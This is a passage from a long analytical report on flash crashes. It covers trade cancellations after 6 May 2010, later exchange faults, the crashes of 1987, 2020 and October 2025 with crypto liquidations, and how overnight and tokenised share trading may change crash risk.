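Official counts of the cancellations differ. On 11 May, Schapiro gave a figure of 286 securities, which was probably an early count. A week later, CFTC and SEC staff counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities, 227 of them exchange-traded funds. Their final report gave only round figures.

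The count of 20,761 is slightly too high for the 60% rule because it includes every trade the exchanges cancelled that day. Only 18,251 of those trades took place between 2:40 and 3:00. About 1,200 of the 20,761 were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price, and nearly all of these were made after 3:00.

### Who got their money back

Suppose a share traded at $40 at 2:40, so the 60% rule applied to sales at $16 or less. Two investors had each placed a stop-loss order for 100 shares. One investor's shares sold at $17 and the other's, a moment later, at $15.

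The exchange cancels the sale at $15, and that investor again owns shares worth about $4,000 once the price recovers. The sale at $17 stands, so that investor keeps $1,700 and has lost $2,300, ending up much worse off than the seller who got the lower price. The buyer who paid $17 also does better than the one who paid $15, making a profit of $2,300 instead of nothing.

Many more sellers were in the first investor's position than in the second's. The table uses the staff's trade counts for 2:40 to 3:00, which leave out trades with unreliable times. The losses are estimates based on what the shares would have sold for at 2:40.

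| Price compared with 2:40 | Trades | Shares | Sellers' estimated loss | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10% below | 4.9 million | 1.3 billion | Nearly $380 million for every 1% of average shortfall | Stood |
| 10% to 20% below | 63,890 | 22.2 million | $58 million to $131 million | Stood |
| 20% to 60% below | 23,236 | 7.6 million | $49 million to $79 million | Stood |
| More than 60% below | 14,473 | 4.5 million | At most about $180 million | Cancelled |

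By these estimates, the cancellations reversed roughly half of sellers' losses on trades priced more than 10% below the 2:40 level. They did not help the much larger number who sold at slightly depressed prices, although some of those sellers' losses reflected the day's bad news. A cancellation threshold of 30% would have voided about 10,300 more sales.

In trades that were not cancelled, sellers bore the losses unless a broker chose to compensate them, and buyers kept the gains. The cancellations benefited short sellers as well as shareholders, since 42% of the cancelled trades were short sales.

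The cancellations probably saved buyers even more than sellers. In about 1,200 trades, buyers had agreed to pay more than 90% above the 2:40 price. They owed $457 million for some 268,000 shares, or about $1,700 each on average. The shares in the cancelled trades had typically been worth less than $40 at 2:40, so the buyers had probably overpaid by more than $400 million.

This is the best evidence that cancelling trades kept losses from spreading. If the trades had stood, a program that bought 1,000 shares at nearly $100,000 each would have left its owner owing almost $100 million, enough to bankrupt a small trading firm and leave its broker to cover the debt.

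### Why the prospect of cancellation keeps buyers away

Cancelling a sale also cancels a purchase, and the market badly needed some of those purchases. Cancellation is riskiest for a buyer who hedges. Suppose an arbitrage firm buys 1,000 units of a fund at a discount and simultaneously sells short $40,000 of the shares that the fund holds. If both trades stand, the firm locks in the discount as profit.

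If the exchange cancels the purchase, the firm is left with only the short sale. It has to buy those shares back, and if they have risen by 6% in the meantime, about as much as the E-mini rose after its low, it loses $2,400. The purchase is worth making on average only if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

where p is the chance of cancellation, G is the gain if the purchase stands and L is the loss if it doesn't.

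| Price paid per unit | Discount | Gain if the purchase stands | Loss if the exchange cancels it | Buying pays if the chance of cancellation is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $38 | 5% | $2,000 | $2,400 | 45% |
| $36 | 10% | $4,000 | $2,400 | 63% |
| $32 | 20% | $8,000 | $2,400 | 77% |
| $15 | 63% | $25,000 | $2,400 | 91% |

On 6 May nobody could estimate the chance of cancellation well, because the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the close. A firm that remembered the usual threshold of 10% to 20% had good reason to expect the exchanges to cancel a purchase at a 20% discount. Such purchases stood, so fear of cancellation probably kept away buyers whose trades would have been safe.

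The firm can't count on a falling market to make its leftover short sale profitable. Exchanges are most likely to cancel a purchase after prices have risen, when the short sale is losing money, because a quick rebound makes the low price look like an error rather than a response to news. If they decide after the market closes, the firm may have to wait until morning to exit the position.

A buyer who quickly resells faces the same problem. If someone buys at $15 and resells at $38, and the exchange voids only the first trade, they have sold shares they don't own. Gary DeWaal, a lawyer at Katten, told Bloomberg after a later cancellation that traders often open or close other positions automatically in response to a trade, and are stuck with those positions when the exchange voids it.

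Some firms worried about cancellations on 6 May, and CFTC and SEC staff concluded in their final report that uncertainty about cancellations can make traders less willing to supply liquidity. Many of the people they interviewed also complained that outsiders could not follow how the exchanges had chosen 60% as the threshold for cancelling trades.

It is hard to say how many buyers stayed away for this reason, because the same firms were also worried about faulty data and their own losses. The fear probably mattered most in exchange-traded funds, whose market makers normally hedge what they buy.

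### Thresholds set in advance

On 10 May 2010 Schapiro met the heads of six markets and FINRA, and they agreed that the standards for erroneous trades had to be clear to everyone. The exchanges then wrote numerical thresholds into their rules. NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions* covers trades with "an obvious error in any term", such as the price or the number of shares. In practice a trader's mistake isn't enough to get a trade cancelled if the price is close to the market, and exchanges did not cancel Citigroup's accidental sales in 2022.

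The price bands introduced in 2013 reduced the need for cancellations by preventing most of the bad trades. With a 5% band around $40, neither investor in the earlier example could have sold below $38. Exchanges also gave up most of their power to cancel trades inside the bands during regular hours, according to *Rulemaking Suggestions in Light of the Events of June 3, 2024* (Galik, 2024). A firm that buys at $38 can therefore hedge with little fear that an exchange will void the purchase.

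This addresses the problem of 2010 well, but it relies on the bands being in place and centred on a sensible price. Technical faults have undermined the bands twice since then.

### The missing auctions of January 2023

On the evening of 23 January 2023, staff at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched on a backup trading system for maintenance. They later tried to shut it down but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) describes what followed.

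Overnight, the backup sent out quotes with a price and quantity of zero for 2,824 of the exchange's 3,421 securities. The main system was programmed to treat a published quote as a sign that a security's opening auction had already taken place, so at 9:30 a.m. it skipped the auctions for those securities and went straight to ordinary trading. It also cancelled the orders that investors had entered only for the auction, which left fewer orders to trade against.

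A security's first trade of the day normally sets its price bands, so no band limits that trade. According to an NYSE statement reproduced by Markets Media, more trades went through before the new bands reached the exchange. One company's shares swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. In 84 securities, the first trade was so far from the market price that the bands formed around the wrong level and soon triggered a pause. At 9:48 the exchange still reported its status as normal, and its staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

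The NYSE cancelled trades made before the bands took effect at prices too far from a reference price. It cancelled 4,341 in all, according to *NYSE busts 4,341 trades after 'manual error' caused wild price swings*. MIAX Pearl Equities (2023), a rival exchange, reviewed its own trades from the same period and let them all stand.

Cancellation helped here because it covered a gap left by the bands. It did not undo every loss, and the NYSE paid its members more than $5.77 million for claims. In March 2026 the exchange agreed to pay a $9 million penalty to settle the SEC's case.

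### The Berkshire Hathaway trades of June 2024

The second fault affected the shared data feed that publishes prices and price bands for the whole industry. On 3 June 2024, shortly after a software change, Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to fall from about $622,000 to $185. Fortune (2024) reported that about a dozen trades took place at $185.10 before the NYSE halted the shares. The NYSE said it would cancel trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30. That cutoff is 3% below about $622,390, and 3% is the usual threshold for shares priced above $50.

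The sellers at $185 got their shares back, but the exchange did not void those trades until nearly 4 p.m. For almost two hours, the last displayed price remained $185. Many small investors sent market orders to buy during the halt, apparently hoping to pay $185. When trading resumed at 11:35, their orders opened the shares at $648,000 and pushed them to $741,971 within 98 seconds. The price then dropped by more than $100,000 in a single step.

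Brokers asked the exchanges to cancel the purchases at these high prices. The exchanges replied that they had no authority to cancel them because the trades were inside the price bands. Berkshire's band extended 10% above and below the average price of recent trades, and just after a reopening there are few trades to average. As buyers paid more, the average rose, and the upper limit rose with it.

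Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, took over many of its customers' purchases. Its *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024) put the firm's losses at about $48 million, including losses on hedges, and said the NYSE had rejected its claims for compensation. Milan Galik, the firm's chief executive, then asked the SEC to let exchanges cancel trades inside the bands in extraordinary circumstances, perhaps only if most exchanges agreed.

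Galik had an obvious interest, but he is probably right that the late correction did harm. Had the NYSE voided the $185 trades before reopening the shares, many customers might have withdrawn their orders. The case for restoring discretion is weaker, because someone who sold Berkshire at $700,000 that morning helped bring the price back down, and would have had less reason to sell if the exchange might void the trade that evening. Requiring most exchanges to agree would make cancellations rarer, but traders still wouldn't know beforehand which trades were safe.

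Galik's other suggestions avoid this problem. One was to limit the band for shares above $10,000 to 5% or $25,000, whichever is smaller. Another was to make the reference price move more slowly after a halt caused by an exchange fault, by including the last orderly price before it.

### What makes cancellation possible

An exchange can cancel a trade because it runs the system that matched the orders, records the price and time, and knows which member firms were on each side. Those firms have accepted its rules, so it can make a buyer give up a bargain without going to court.

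Exchanges that trade the same share also have to cooperate on cancellations. Nasdaq accounted for 12,306 of the trades cancelled on 6 May 2010 and NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, for 4,903. The NYSE itself had none, probably because it slows trading in a share after a sharp price move. If each exchange had set its own threshold for cancelling trades, two investors who sold the same share at the same price could have had one sale cancelled and the other upheld, depending on where their brokers had sent the orders.

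Trades are much easier to cancel before settlement, which is when the shares and the money change hands. In 2010, US share trades settled after three business days, so on the evening of 6 May an exchange only had to withdraw an instruction to deliver. Once a trade has settled, the buyer may have passed the shares on or the seller may have spent the money. The United States cut the delay to one business day in May 2024. ThinkAdvisor's *NYSE Fixes Issue That Showed 99% Drops, Triggered Trading Halts* (2024) noted that the Berkshire fault came while the market was still adapting to the change. Exchanges can still void trades on the same evening, but they have less time to investigate first.

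An exchange must also be willing to void trades. Cole (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades*, reports that bitcoin fell to about $17,000 in November 2026 on the Canadian-dollar market of Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange. That was 71% below its US-dollar price. Kraken refused to reverse the trades and said its platform had processed the orders correctly.

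## The view that favourable circumstances limited the damage

On this view, returning buyers, pauses, firms' own stops and cancellations all helped, but they depended on favourable circumstances and would have achieved much less on a worse day. Funds could buy a falling index fairly safely because nothing terrible had just happened to the companies in it. Trading firms could stop and wait because few of them had lenders who would sell their holdings. Exchanges could easily void the worst trades of 6 May 2010 because the shares had not yet changed hands.

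The best evidence comes from other crashes in which some of the favourable circumstances were missing, since nobody can rerun 6 May with Greece in default or with traders deeper in debt.

### What was in place on 6 May 2010

A price can return to its old level only if buyers still think that level is reasonable. By 2:32 p.m. the E-mini had already fallen on the news from Europe, and little more bad news arrived in the next half-hour. A fund that bought at 1,056 points, guessing that nothing new had happened, was right. If a government had defaulted at 2:40, the same fund might have lost heavily.

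Buyers also need to be at work, and the crash came on a Thursday afternoon. In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), CME Group's chief executive reported that more than 8,300 accounts traded the E-mini between 2:00 and 3:00 p.m. Markets can recover outside office hours, as the pound did in 2016, when it fell just after midnight in London and mostly reversed the fall within ten minutes. But currency dealers work around the clock, and in 2010 most traders of US shares did not.

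Few holders had to sell because of debt, although futures traders were highly leveraged. At 2:32 an E-mini contract was worth about $55,600, roughly ten times the $5,625 deposit. By the time the price reached its low, the contract's owner had lost about $2,800, or half the deposit. But brokers generally gave customers hours to add money, and much of the loss had been recovered by the close. Small investors' stop-loss orders did cause automatic sales, but those orders were voluntary.

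Central clearing kept the losses from spreading. One futures trader's loss is another's gain, so a crash costs futures traders nothing as a group, provided everyone pays. VoxEU's *Black Monday thirty years after* explains how one missed payment can lead to another. If firm A owes B $50 million and B owes C the same amount, B may not be able to pay C if A can't pay B. A clearing house prevents this by paying B itself, using A's deposit first and then its own money and a fund that all its members pay into. It did not need the fund on 6 May, because every member paid.

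The three days between a share trade and its settlement gave exchanges time to cancel trades. The delay also reduced the cash market makers needed, because a firm that bought and resold the same shares had to pay only the difference.

The E-mini traded on a single exchange, so one computer could pause all trading in it. The CME also gave every market order a price limit three points from the best available price, so a seller couldn't trade against a bid far below the market. Donohue said the CME had cancelled no trades.

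No single operator ran the market for shares. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, but the shares kept falling for another 83 seconds. Donohue attributed this further fall to orders moving to other exchanges. Accenture fell to one cent in the same way. Donohue gave 3M as a third example, but by his own figures 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in it.

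### October 1987, when prices did not come back

The crash of 19 October 1987 began with real news. An unexpectedly large trade deficit had pushed interest rates up, and a tax proposal had hurt the shares of expected takeover targets. The Dow lost 22.6% that day and 31% in four trading days, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988). It took almost two years to regain its August 1987 peak.

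Much of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund holds fewer shares as prices fall. For example, a fund using such a model might keep 80% of its money in shares when an index is at 100, but only 60% when it is at 90. Each fall triggers a new order to sell, and if many funds use similar models, their sales cause the next fall. By contrast, Waddell & Reed's program in 2010 had a fixed number of contracts to sell.

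Three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares and another $2.8 billion of futures on 19 October 1987. Other investors knew that more such sales were coming and sold first. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) notes that regulators disagreed about how much this selling mattered. The acting head of the CFTC said that the trading records did not match the theory that portfolio insurance and arbitrage had driven prices down in a spiral.

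Central clearing barely survived. The CME's clearing house demanded about ten times the usual payments from members who had lost money. It collected from losers before it paid winners, so a trader whose gains and losses cancelled out still had to find cash to cover the losses before receiving the gains. This left some potential buyers short of money at the worst time.

The CME's members borrowed from the clearing house's four settlement banks, which were already worried about lending so much to securities firms. On the morning of 20 October, the Federal Reserve said it was ready to supply liquidity, and its officials called large banks to encourage them to keep lending. Citicorp lent securities firms $1.4 billion that day, compared with its usual $200 million to $400 million. The CME's members met their payments before the market opened.

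Even so, by noon two members had not received the money they were owed. Carlson reports that the delay started false rumours that the clearing house was insolvent, which kept some investors from trading. A computer fault had also disrupted transfers between New York and Chicago for two and a half hours. Prices began a sustained rise later that afternoon, as enough companies announced share buybacks.

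*The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash* notes that there was no recession and there were no significant bank runs, so the losses did not spread far, although prices stayed low. Clearing helped limit the damage, but it worked because banks were willing to lend and the central bank supported them. The payments of 6 May 2010 were a much easier test of clearing, because most of the fall had reversed by the close.

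### March 2020, when the safest bonds fell

US Treasury bonds usually rise in price when shares fall, because investors want something safe. They did so at first in March 2020. But between 9 and 18 March, while trading pauses were interrupting the fall in shares, the price of the ten-year bond dropped, raising its yield from about 0.5% to about 1.2%.

Many holders sold because they needed cash, though little in the news suggested that the bonds were worth less. Investment funds had to repay departing investors, and some foreign central banks wanted dollars. Hedge funds that had bought Treasuries with borrowed money had to sell when their losses grew and they had to post more collateral. The dealers who normally buy from such sellers had limited capacity to hold more bonds.

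On 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, and on 23 March it dropped the limit. By mid-April it had bought more than $1 trillion, and trading had become much calmer. In October 2014, by contrast, Treasury prices spiked and fell back within minutes without any help from the central bank.

Treasuries had a sensible price to return to in this episode, but too many holders had to sell, and the firms that might have bought had too little capacity to do so. This seriously weakens the idea that a sound asset will always attract buyers when it gets cheap.

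### How an exchange closes a borrower's position

Forced selling is faster on cryptocurrency exchanges, where much of the trading is in perpetual futures. These contracts never expire, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep their price close to that of the coin they track. As with the E-mini, a trader deposits only a fraction of the contract's value, but the exchange checks the deposit continuously and can close the position without asking.

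Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 and buys contracts on 100 coins at $100 each. The position is worth $10,000, so the trader has ten times leverage.

| Price of the coin | Value of the position | Loss | Deposit left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $10,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| $95 | $9,500 | $500 | $500 |
| $92 | $9,200 | $800 | $200 |
| $90 | $9,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $85 | $8,500 | $1,500 | $500 short |

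If the exchange's rules require at least $200, it takes over the position at $92 and starts selling, which is called forced liquidation. If the exchange finds buyers at $91, the loss is $900 and the deposit covers it. If the order book is thin and the average selling price is $85, the loss is $1,500, which is $500 more than the trader put down.

Exchanges usually keep an insurance fund for such shortfalls. If the fund can't cover them, the exchange uses automatic deleveraging, which takes the money from traders who bet correctly. Details differ, but in a simple version the exchange picks a trader who sold contracts on 100 coins at $100 and is now $1,500 ahead. It closes this trader's position against the borrower's at $90, the price at which the borrower's deposit runs out. The trader gets $1,000 instead of $1,500, and the other $500 covers the shortfall.

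*Autodeleveraging* (2025) calls a clearing house the closest equivalent in traditional finance, but a clearing house uses deposits and a shared fund so that winners normally get paid in full. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that crypto exchanges are less likely to recover a debt later because customers may hold their coins themselves, which makes them hard to seize. The exchange therefore settles the shortfall at once, by rule.

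One advantage of automatic deleveraging in a crash is that the exchange closes the position without selling into the order book. But it can hurt market makers badly. If the winner in the example also owned 100 coins and had sold the contracts as a hedge, closing the contracts would leave the coins unprotected, and the firm would lose $100 for every further dollar the price fell. It might well sell the coins or stop bidding.

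Forced sales can also set off more forced sales. If every dollar of them lowers prices enough to trigger another b dollars, an initial sale of S leads to a total of

S / (1 − b)

as long as b is below one. If b is 0.5, the total is twice the initial sale, and if b is 0.9, it is ten times as large. At one or above, the chain continues until there is nothing left to liquidate or enough new buyers arrive.

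### The crypto crash of 10 and 11 October 2025

Traders were already nervous on Thursday 9 October, after China tightened export controls on rare earth elements, according to Ved's *The Great De-Leveraging*. On Friday President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The worst selling began at 20:50 UTC, or 4:50 p.m. in New York, after regular trading had ended on the main share exchanges and when many offices were about to close for the weekend.

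Bitcoin fell from a high of about $122,600 on Friday to a low of about $104,800, and smaller coins fell much further. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that ATOM, the coin of a project called Cosmos, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Bitcoin's fall of about 14.5% wiped out anyone who had bought at the high with more than about seven times leverage, while a coin that halves in price wipes out even a trader with twice leverage.

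Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in roughly a day, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Amberdata's *How $3.21B Vanished in 60 Seconds* gives a total of $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. The two counts may cover different exchanges and periods. Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference because Binance no longer publishes its records of individual liquidations, according to *Where does the criticality live?* (2026).

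Even the larger figure, $19 billion, measures the size of traders' positions rather than their losses. Traders had financed most of these positions with leverage. If the average leverage had been ten, the deposits behind them would have been about $1.9 billion. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* therefore seems wrong to describe $19.3 billion as "value destroyed". The law firm also counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts, so the average position was worth at most about $12,000, and many of the traders were probably individuals with modest sums.

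The order in which exchanges closed positions is clearest on Hyperliquid, an exchange that specialises in perpetual futures. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) found that Hyperliquid automatically deleveraged about $2 billion of positions, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. A first wave of $177 million mostly involved smaller coins. A later wave of $387 million mainly involved ether, solana, bitcoin and XRP, which are among the largest coins.

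Falling collateral values added to the damage on Binance. Some customers had put up tokens meant to hold a steady value, such as USDe, which normally trades at about a dollar. USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere. A trader who had deposited $1,000 of USDe then had only $650 of collateral at Binance's price, and could lose the position even if the price of the coin they had bet on barely moved.

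It is uncertain how much of the crash was due to the news and how much to forced selling. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) classes it as externally triggered, because prices beforehand did not show a warning sign that preceded five of seven similar crashes. It also describes the chain of liquidations as subcritical (b is below one). If that is right, the forced sales multiplied the original selling but could not have kept the crash going by themselves. But a crash in April 2025 also followed tariff news and did show the warning sign, so the sign does not reliably distinguish externally triggered crashes from others.

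Prices partly recovered. Trump softened his tone on Sunday, and by Monday bitcoin was back at about $115,000, more than halfway back to its earlier high. Someone who had bought ten coins at $100 without borrowing would have lost little if the price returned to $100. The trader in the example would have owned nothing by then, because the exchange had sold the position near the low. More than a million borrowers lost their positions in October 2025 without doing anything, whereas most investors who did nothing on 6 May 2010 were almost unharmed.

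Binance paid about $283 million to customers who lost money because USDe and two other tokens lost their normal value on its platform. Without accepting liability, it later offered $300 million in vouchers to other customers with large liquidation losses. It also set aside $100 million for loans to trading firms. Customers who lost money only because they were in debt when prices fell could therefore get at most a voucher, and nobody restored their positions.

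Jenna Wright, an executive at LMAX Group, which runs trading platforms, argues in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed a real test, because there was no general breakdown like the one in 2022, when several large crypto firms failed. This is a fair point about the exchanges, most of which kept operating. But they survived partly by passing losses to their customers, including some who had bet correctly. FTI Consulting also notes that the crash started a wider fall in crypto prices that was still going on in December.

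### Which conditions mattered most

The table compares 6 May 2010 with the three worse episodes.

| Condition | Shares and futures, 6 May 2010 | Shares and futures, October 1987 | Treasuries, March 2020 | Crypto, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clear price to return to | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Enough buyers with cash and staff | Yes, in futures | Not at first | No | Not at first |
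| Few forced sellers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Central clearing | Yes | Yes, with strain | For part of the market | No, on the main exchanges |
| Time before settlement | Three days for shares | Five days for shares | Usually one day | Almost none |
| One operator for the leading market | Yes | Yes, but without an automatic pause | No | No |

Four cases can't prove much, especially as several conditions failed together each time. Still, the three worse episodes all had many forced sellers, unlike 6 May. Clearing and slow settlement seem to limit a different kind of damage. They didn't reverse the fall in prices in 1987, but they helped keep one firm's losses from bankrupting others.

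What happened to Treasuries in 2020 suggests that a sound price is not enough to limit the damage unless buyers have the cash to pay it. If this is right, the most worrying change to a market would be one that adds forced sellers or reduces buyers' cash. Several changes now under way in US share trading could do one or the other.

### Share trading at night

NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026. Under the new timetable, trading stops for only one hour a day from Sunday evening to Friday evening. The exchanges want to attract investors in other time zones and to compete with crypto platforms that never close, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026).

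Overnight trading is still light. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of all volume between April and June, up from 0.1% in 2021. An order worth 1% of a day's trading, which would hardly be noticed at noon, would therefore exceed the usual volume of a whole night. A J.P. Morgan analyst quoted in the article expects wider spreads and larger short-term price moves.

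Some buyers will be at their desks, because it is daytime in Asia, but many American fund managers will be asleep. Slower investors like them took many of the contracts in the later part of the 2010 recovery. A longer trading day also leaves less time to fix mistakes. Staff had the whole night to notice their mistake before the NYSE's missing auctions in 2023. Alston & Bird (2026) warns companies that they will also have less time to process events such as dividends and share splits.

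Regulators have kept several favourable conditions in place. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Conditional Exemptive Relief to 24X National Exchange LLC* (2026) notes that the clearing house for US shares received approval in May to support longer trading hours. 24X, a new exchange, had asked to start trading at night before the industry's shared price feed was ready. The SEC refused for now, and said 24X could begin night trading without the feed from 24 January 2027 only if the feed was still not ready. Night traders should therefore be able to compare prices across exchanges, which helps buyers judge whether a sudden fall is real.

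### Tokenised shares and instant settlement

A tokenised share is an ordinary share, or a claim on one, recorded on a blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In March 2026 the SEC gave Nasdaq permission to trade such shares (*Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change*, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Rolls Out Tokenized Stock Trading in Bold Digital Pilot* (2026), the NYSE followed with a similar rule in April, as part of a pilot run by the central depository that already records who owns US shares. Because these plans keep the existing exchanges and depository, they do fairly little to change what would happen in a crash.

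Separate platforms could change more. In the autumn of 2026 the SEC introduced a five-year exemption for tokenised shares, which Kiplinger's *SEC Paves the Way for Blockchain Stock Trading in Landmark Shift* describes as a bridge between traditional markets and blockchains. The NYSE's owner and the crypto exchange OKX then scheduled the launch of a joint platform that never closes for 23 November. Morningstar's *NYSE Affiliate to Launch 24/7 Tokenized Stock Trading This Month* (2026) reports that the platform would offer more than 70 assets, including tokenised shares in Coinbase and Robinhood.

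The main danger is that traders could use tokenised shares as collateral for borrowing on platforms that liquidate automatically. A sudden fall in a share's price while the main exchanges are closed could then trigger forced sales. Whether this becomes a serious risk depends on how much people borrow, and the market is still too new to tell.

Blockchains can also settle a trade within seconds. A seller who already has the money doesn't need to worry about whether the buyer will go bankrupt, so rumours about late payments, like those of October 1987, would do less harm. But instant settlement makes it harder to cancel a trade, and it can require market makers to hold more cash.

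Suppose a market maker buys a million shares at $40 during the day and resells 990,000 at the same price. If all its trades settle together at the end of the day, it pays only for the 10,000 shares it kept, or $400,000. If each trade settles immediately and the firm sometimes holds 100,000 shares, it needs $4 million in cash at those moments. In a crash, when it may want to hold far more shares than usual, it could run out of cash before it reaches its own risk limit.

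### Could new markets adopt the old safeguards?

Supporters of the new markets can reply that most of these circumstances were more than luck, because exchanges and regulators created many of them, often after an earlier disaster, and can do so again. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* notes, for example, that trading pauses were a response to the 1987 crash.

The reply is fairly convincing for overnight share trading. The exchanges are adding price bands for the night, and Nasdaq will also apply its rules for cancelling erroneous trades and its limits on badly priced orders, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Rule Change to Extend Trading*. Markets Media's *Cboe Approved for 23×5 U.S. Equities Trading* (2026) reports that Cboe, another exchange operator, plans to send all its overnight trades through the usual clearing system. Some overnight protections already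 existed in 2010, when the CME kept its share-index futures within 5% of a reference price overnight, a tighter limit than during the day.

Tokenised shares could have the same protections if regulators insist on them. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body, argues in *Tokenized Securities Markets Require Strong Investor Protections, Not Broad Exemptive Relief* that a share remains a share whatever technology records it, and objects to exempting tokenised trading from existing rules. SIFMA's members include firms that would face new competition, but its argument is good because a buyer in a crash needs the same protection whether a depository or a blockchain keeps the records.

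Crypto exchanges would find it harder to pause trading. A pause gives borrowers time to add money, but it exposes the exchange to losses if the price is much lower when trading resumes. If a coin reopens 15% down, a trader with a $10,000 position and ten times leverage has lost $500 more than the deposit. With five times leverage, the deposit would have been $2,000 and $500 would remain. An exchange that wants to pause trading safely therefore has to ask for larger deposits, and it may lose customers to rivals that don't.

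Stock exchanges avoid this problem because a regulator can impose the same rule on all of them. Crypto exchanges operate from many countries, and some run largely on software that no single company controls. They could agree on common rules for trading pauses and deposits, but each would earn more if only the others followed them.

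## Whether prices recover without a pause

The E-mini reached its low on 6 May 2010 just as the pause began, so markets that keep trading through a sudden move are a better test of whether buyers need a pause. If prices in those markets also recover, a recovery doesn't require a pause, though a pause might still make one quicker or more likely.

### Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014

The best-documented case is the spike in US Treasury prices. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), the yield on the ten-year bond fell from 2.02% at 9:33:19 to 1.86% at 9:39:39, then rose to 1.99% by 9:44:35. A fall of 0.16 percentage points in the yield raises the price of a ten-year bond by about 1.4%. The yield regained about four fifths of that fall in five minutes.

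Trading didn't pause during the move. The platforms where dealers trade the bonds themselves had no circuit breakers. The futures exchange had them, but trading there was continuous too. Neither the platforms nor the exchange cancelled any trades, and prices didn't jump from one level to another without trades in between.

The yield had already fallen 11 basis points in the 25 minutes after the weak retail sales figures at 8:30. A surprise of that size would normally move it by about two. Investors who had bet on higher interest rates were also closing their bets, which pushed yields down further. Between 9:30 and 9:45 the order book held about a fifth of its usual depth for that time of day, and trading volume during the spike was six to ten times normal.

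Near the start of the spike, two market orders bought 3,000 and 2,100 ten-year futures contracts, with each contract covering $100,000 of bonds. Orders of this size are not unusual, and neither moved the price much. But other traders did not fully replace the offers these orders used up, so fewer offers were left for later buyers.

Two kinds of firm did most of the trading. Principal trading firms trade their own money, almost entirely through automated programs, and many of them are high-frequency traders. Bank dealers trade for clients as well as for themselves and rely more on people. The table shows what each did in the ten-year bond and its futures. In a self-trade, the same firm is both buyer and seller.

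| Share of the market | Price rising, 9:33 to 9:39 | Price falling, 9:39 to 9:45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal trading firms, bond trading | 73.5% | 62.3% |
| Principal trading firms, futures trading | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Bank dealers, bond trading | 21.4% | 33.6% |
| Bank dealers, futures trading | 14.1% | 24.5% |
| Principal trading firms, bond orders near the best prices | About 80% | About 65% |
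| Bank dealers, bond orders near the best prices | Under 15% | About 30% |
| Self-trades in bonds | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Self-trades in futures | 11.5% | 4.8% |

Principal trading firms protected themselves by cutting the quantities they offered, but kept their bids and offers close together. Bank dealers protected themselves by widening their spreads, and for short periods while prices were rising they offered few or no bonds for sale on the main platforms.

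Principal trading firms also traded on both sides of the move. Some of their programs sold to buyers as the price rose, as a market maker would. Others bought from the offers in the book and pushed the price higher. Staff found that most of this buying added to positions the programs already held, which suggests that it wasn't mainly a hedge for the first group's sales. As a group, the firms ended the 12 minutes with almost the same net position as at the start.

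Self-trading made demand look stronger than it was. A firm that runs several programs separately can end up buying from itself. On ordinary days, such trades made up 5.6% of trading in the ten-year bond and 2.7% in its futures. While the price was rising, they accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buyer-initiated over seller-initiated trades in the bond. A self-trade leaves the firm's holdings unchanged, but it uses up an offer, and other programs may respond to it as if it were real buying. Staff could not establish whether self-trading contributed to the spike.

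### What turned Treasury prices

One clue comes from the futures order book, where traders could see only the ten best prices on each side. Several large offers to sell 30-year bond futures had been waiting above that range. The rising price brought them into view at about 9:39, and it began to fall around the same time. Most of these offers never traded because the price did not reach them.

If the offers turned the price, traders must have reacted to seeing them. A pause is meant to reveal such orders, and here traders may have seen them while trading continued. But the staff's evidence shows only that the offers coincided with the turn in price, not that they caused it.

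Staff at the U.S. Treasury and the other agencies found no single cause for the spike or the reversal. They saw no exceptionally large trade, no sign of a typing error and very few stop-loss orders. A few firms had cancelled a huge number of orders far from the current price, which briefly slowed the exchange's computer. Some programs react to such delays, but staff could not tell whether this delay mattered.

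They also found no equivalent of Waddell & Reed. No type of trader changed its net position in the bonds significantly during the 12 minutes, and the changes in futures were small to modest. Prices therefore seem to have risen and fallen largely through trading among professional firms, without a large group of outside investors coming in to end the spike. However, the data leave out trades between dealers and their customers. Bank dealers became net sellers on the bond platforms as prices fell, and some may have been passing on bonds that customers had just sold them.

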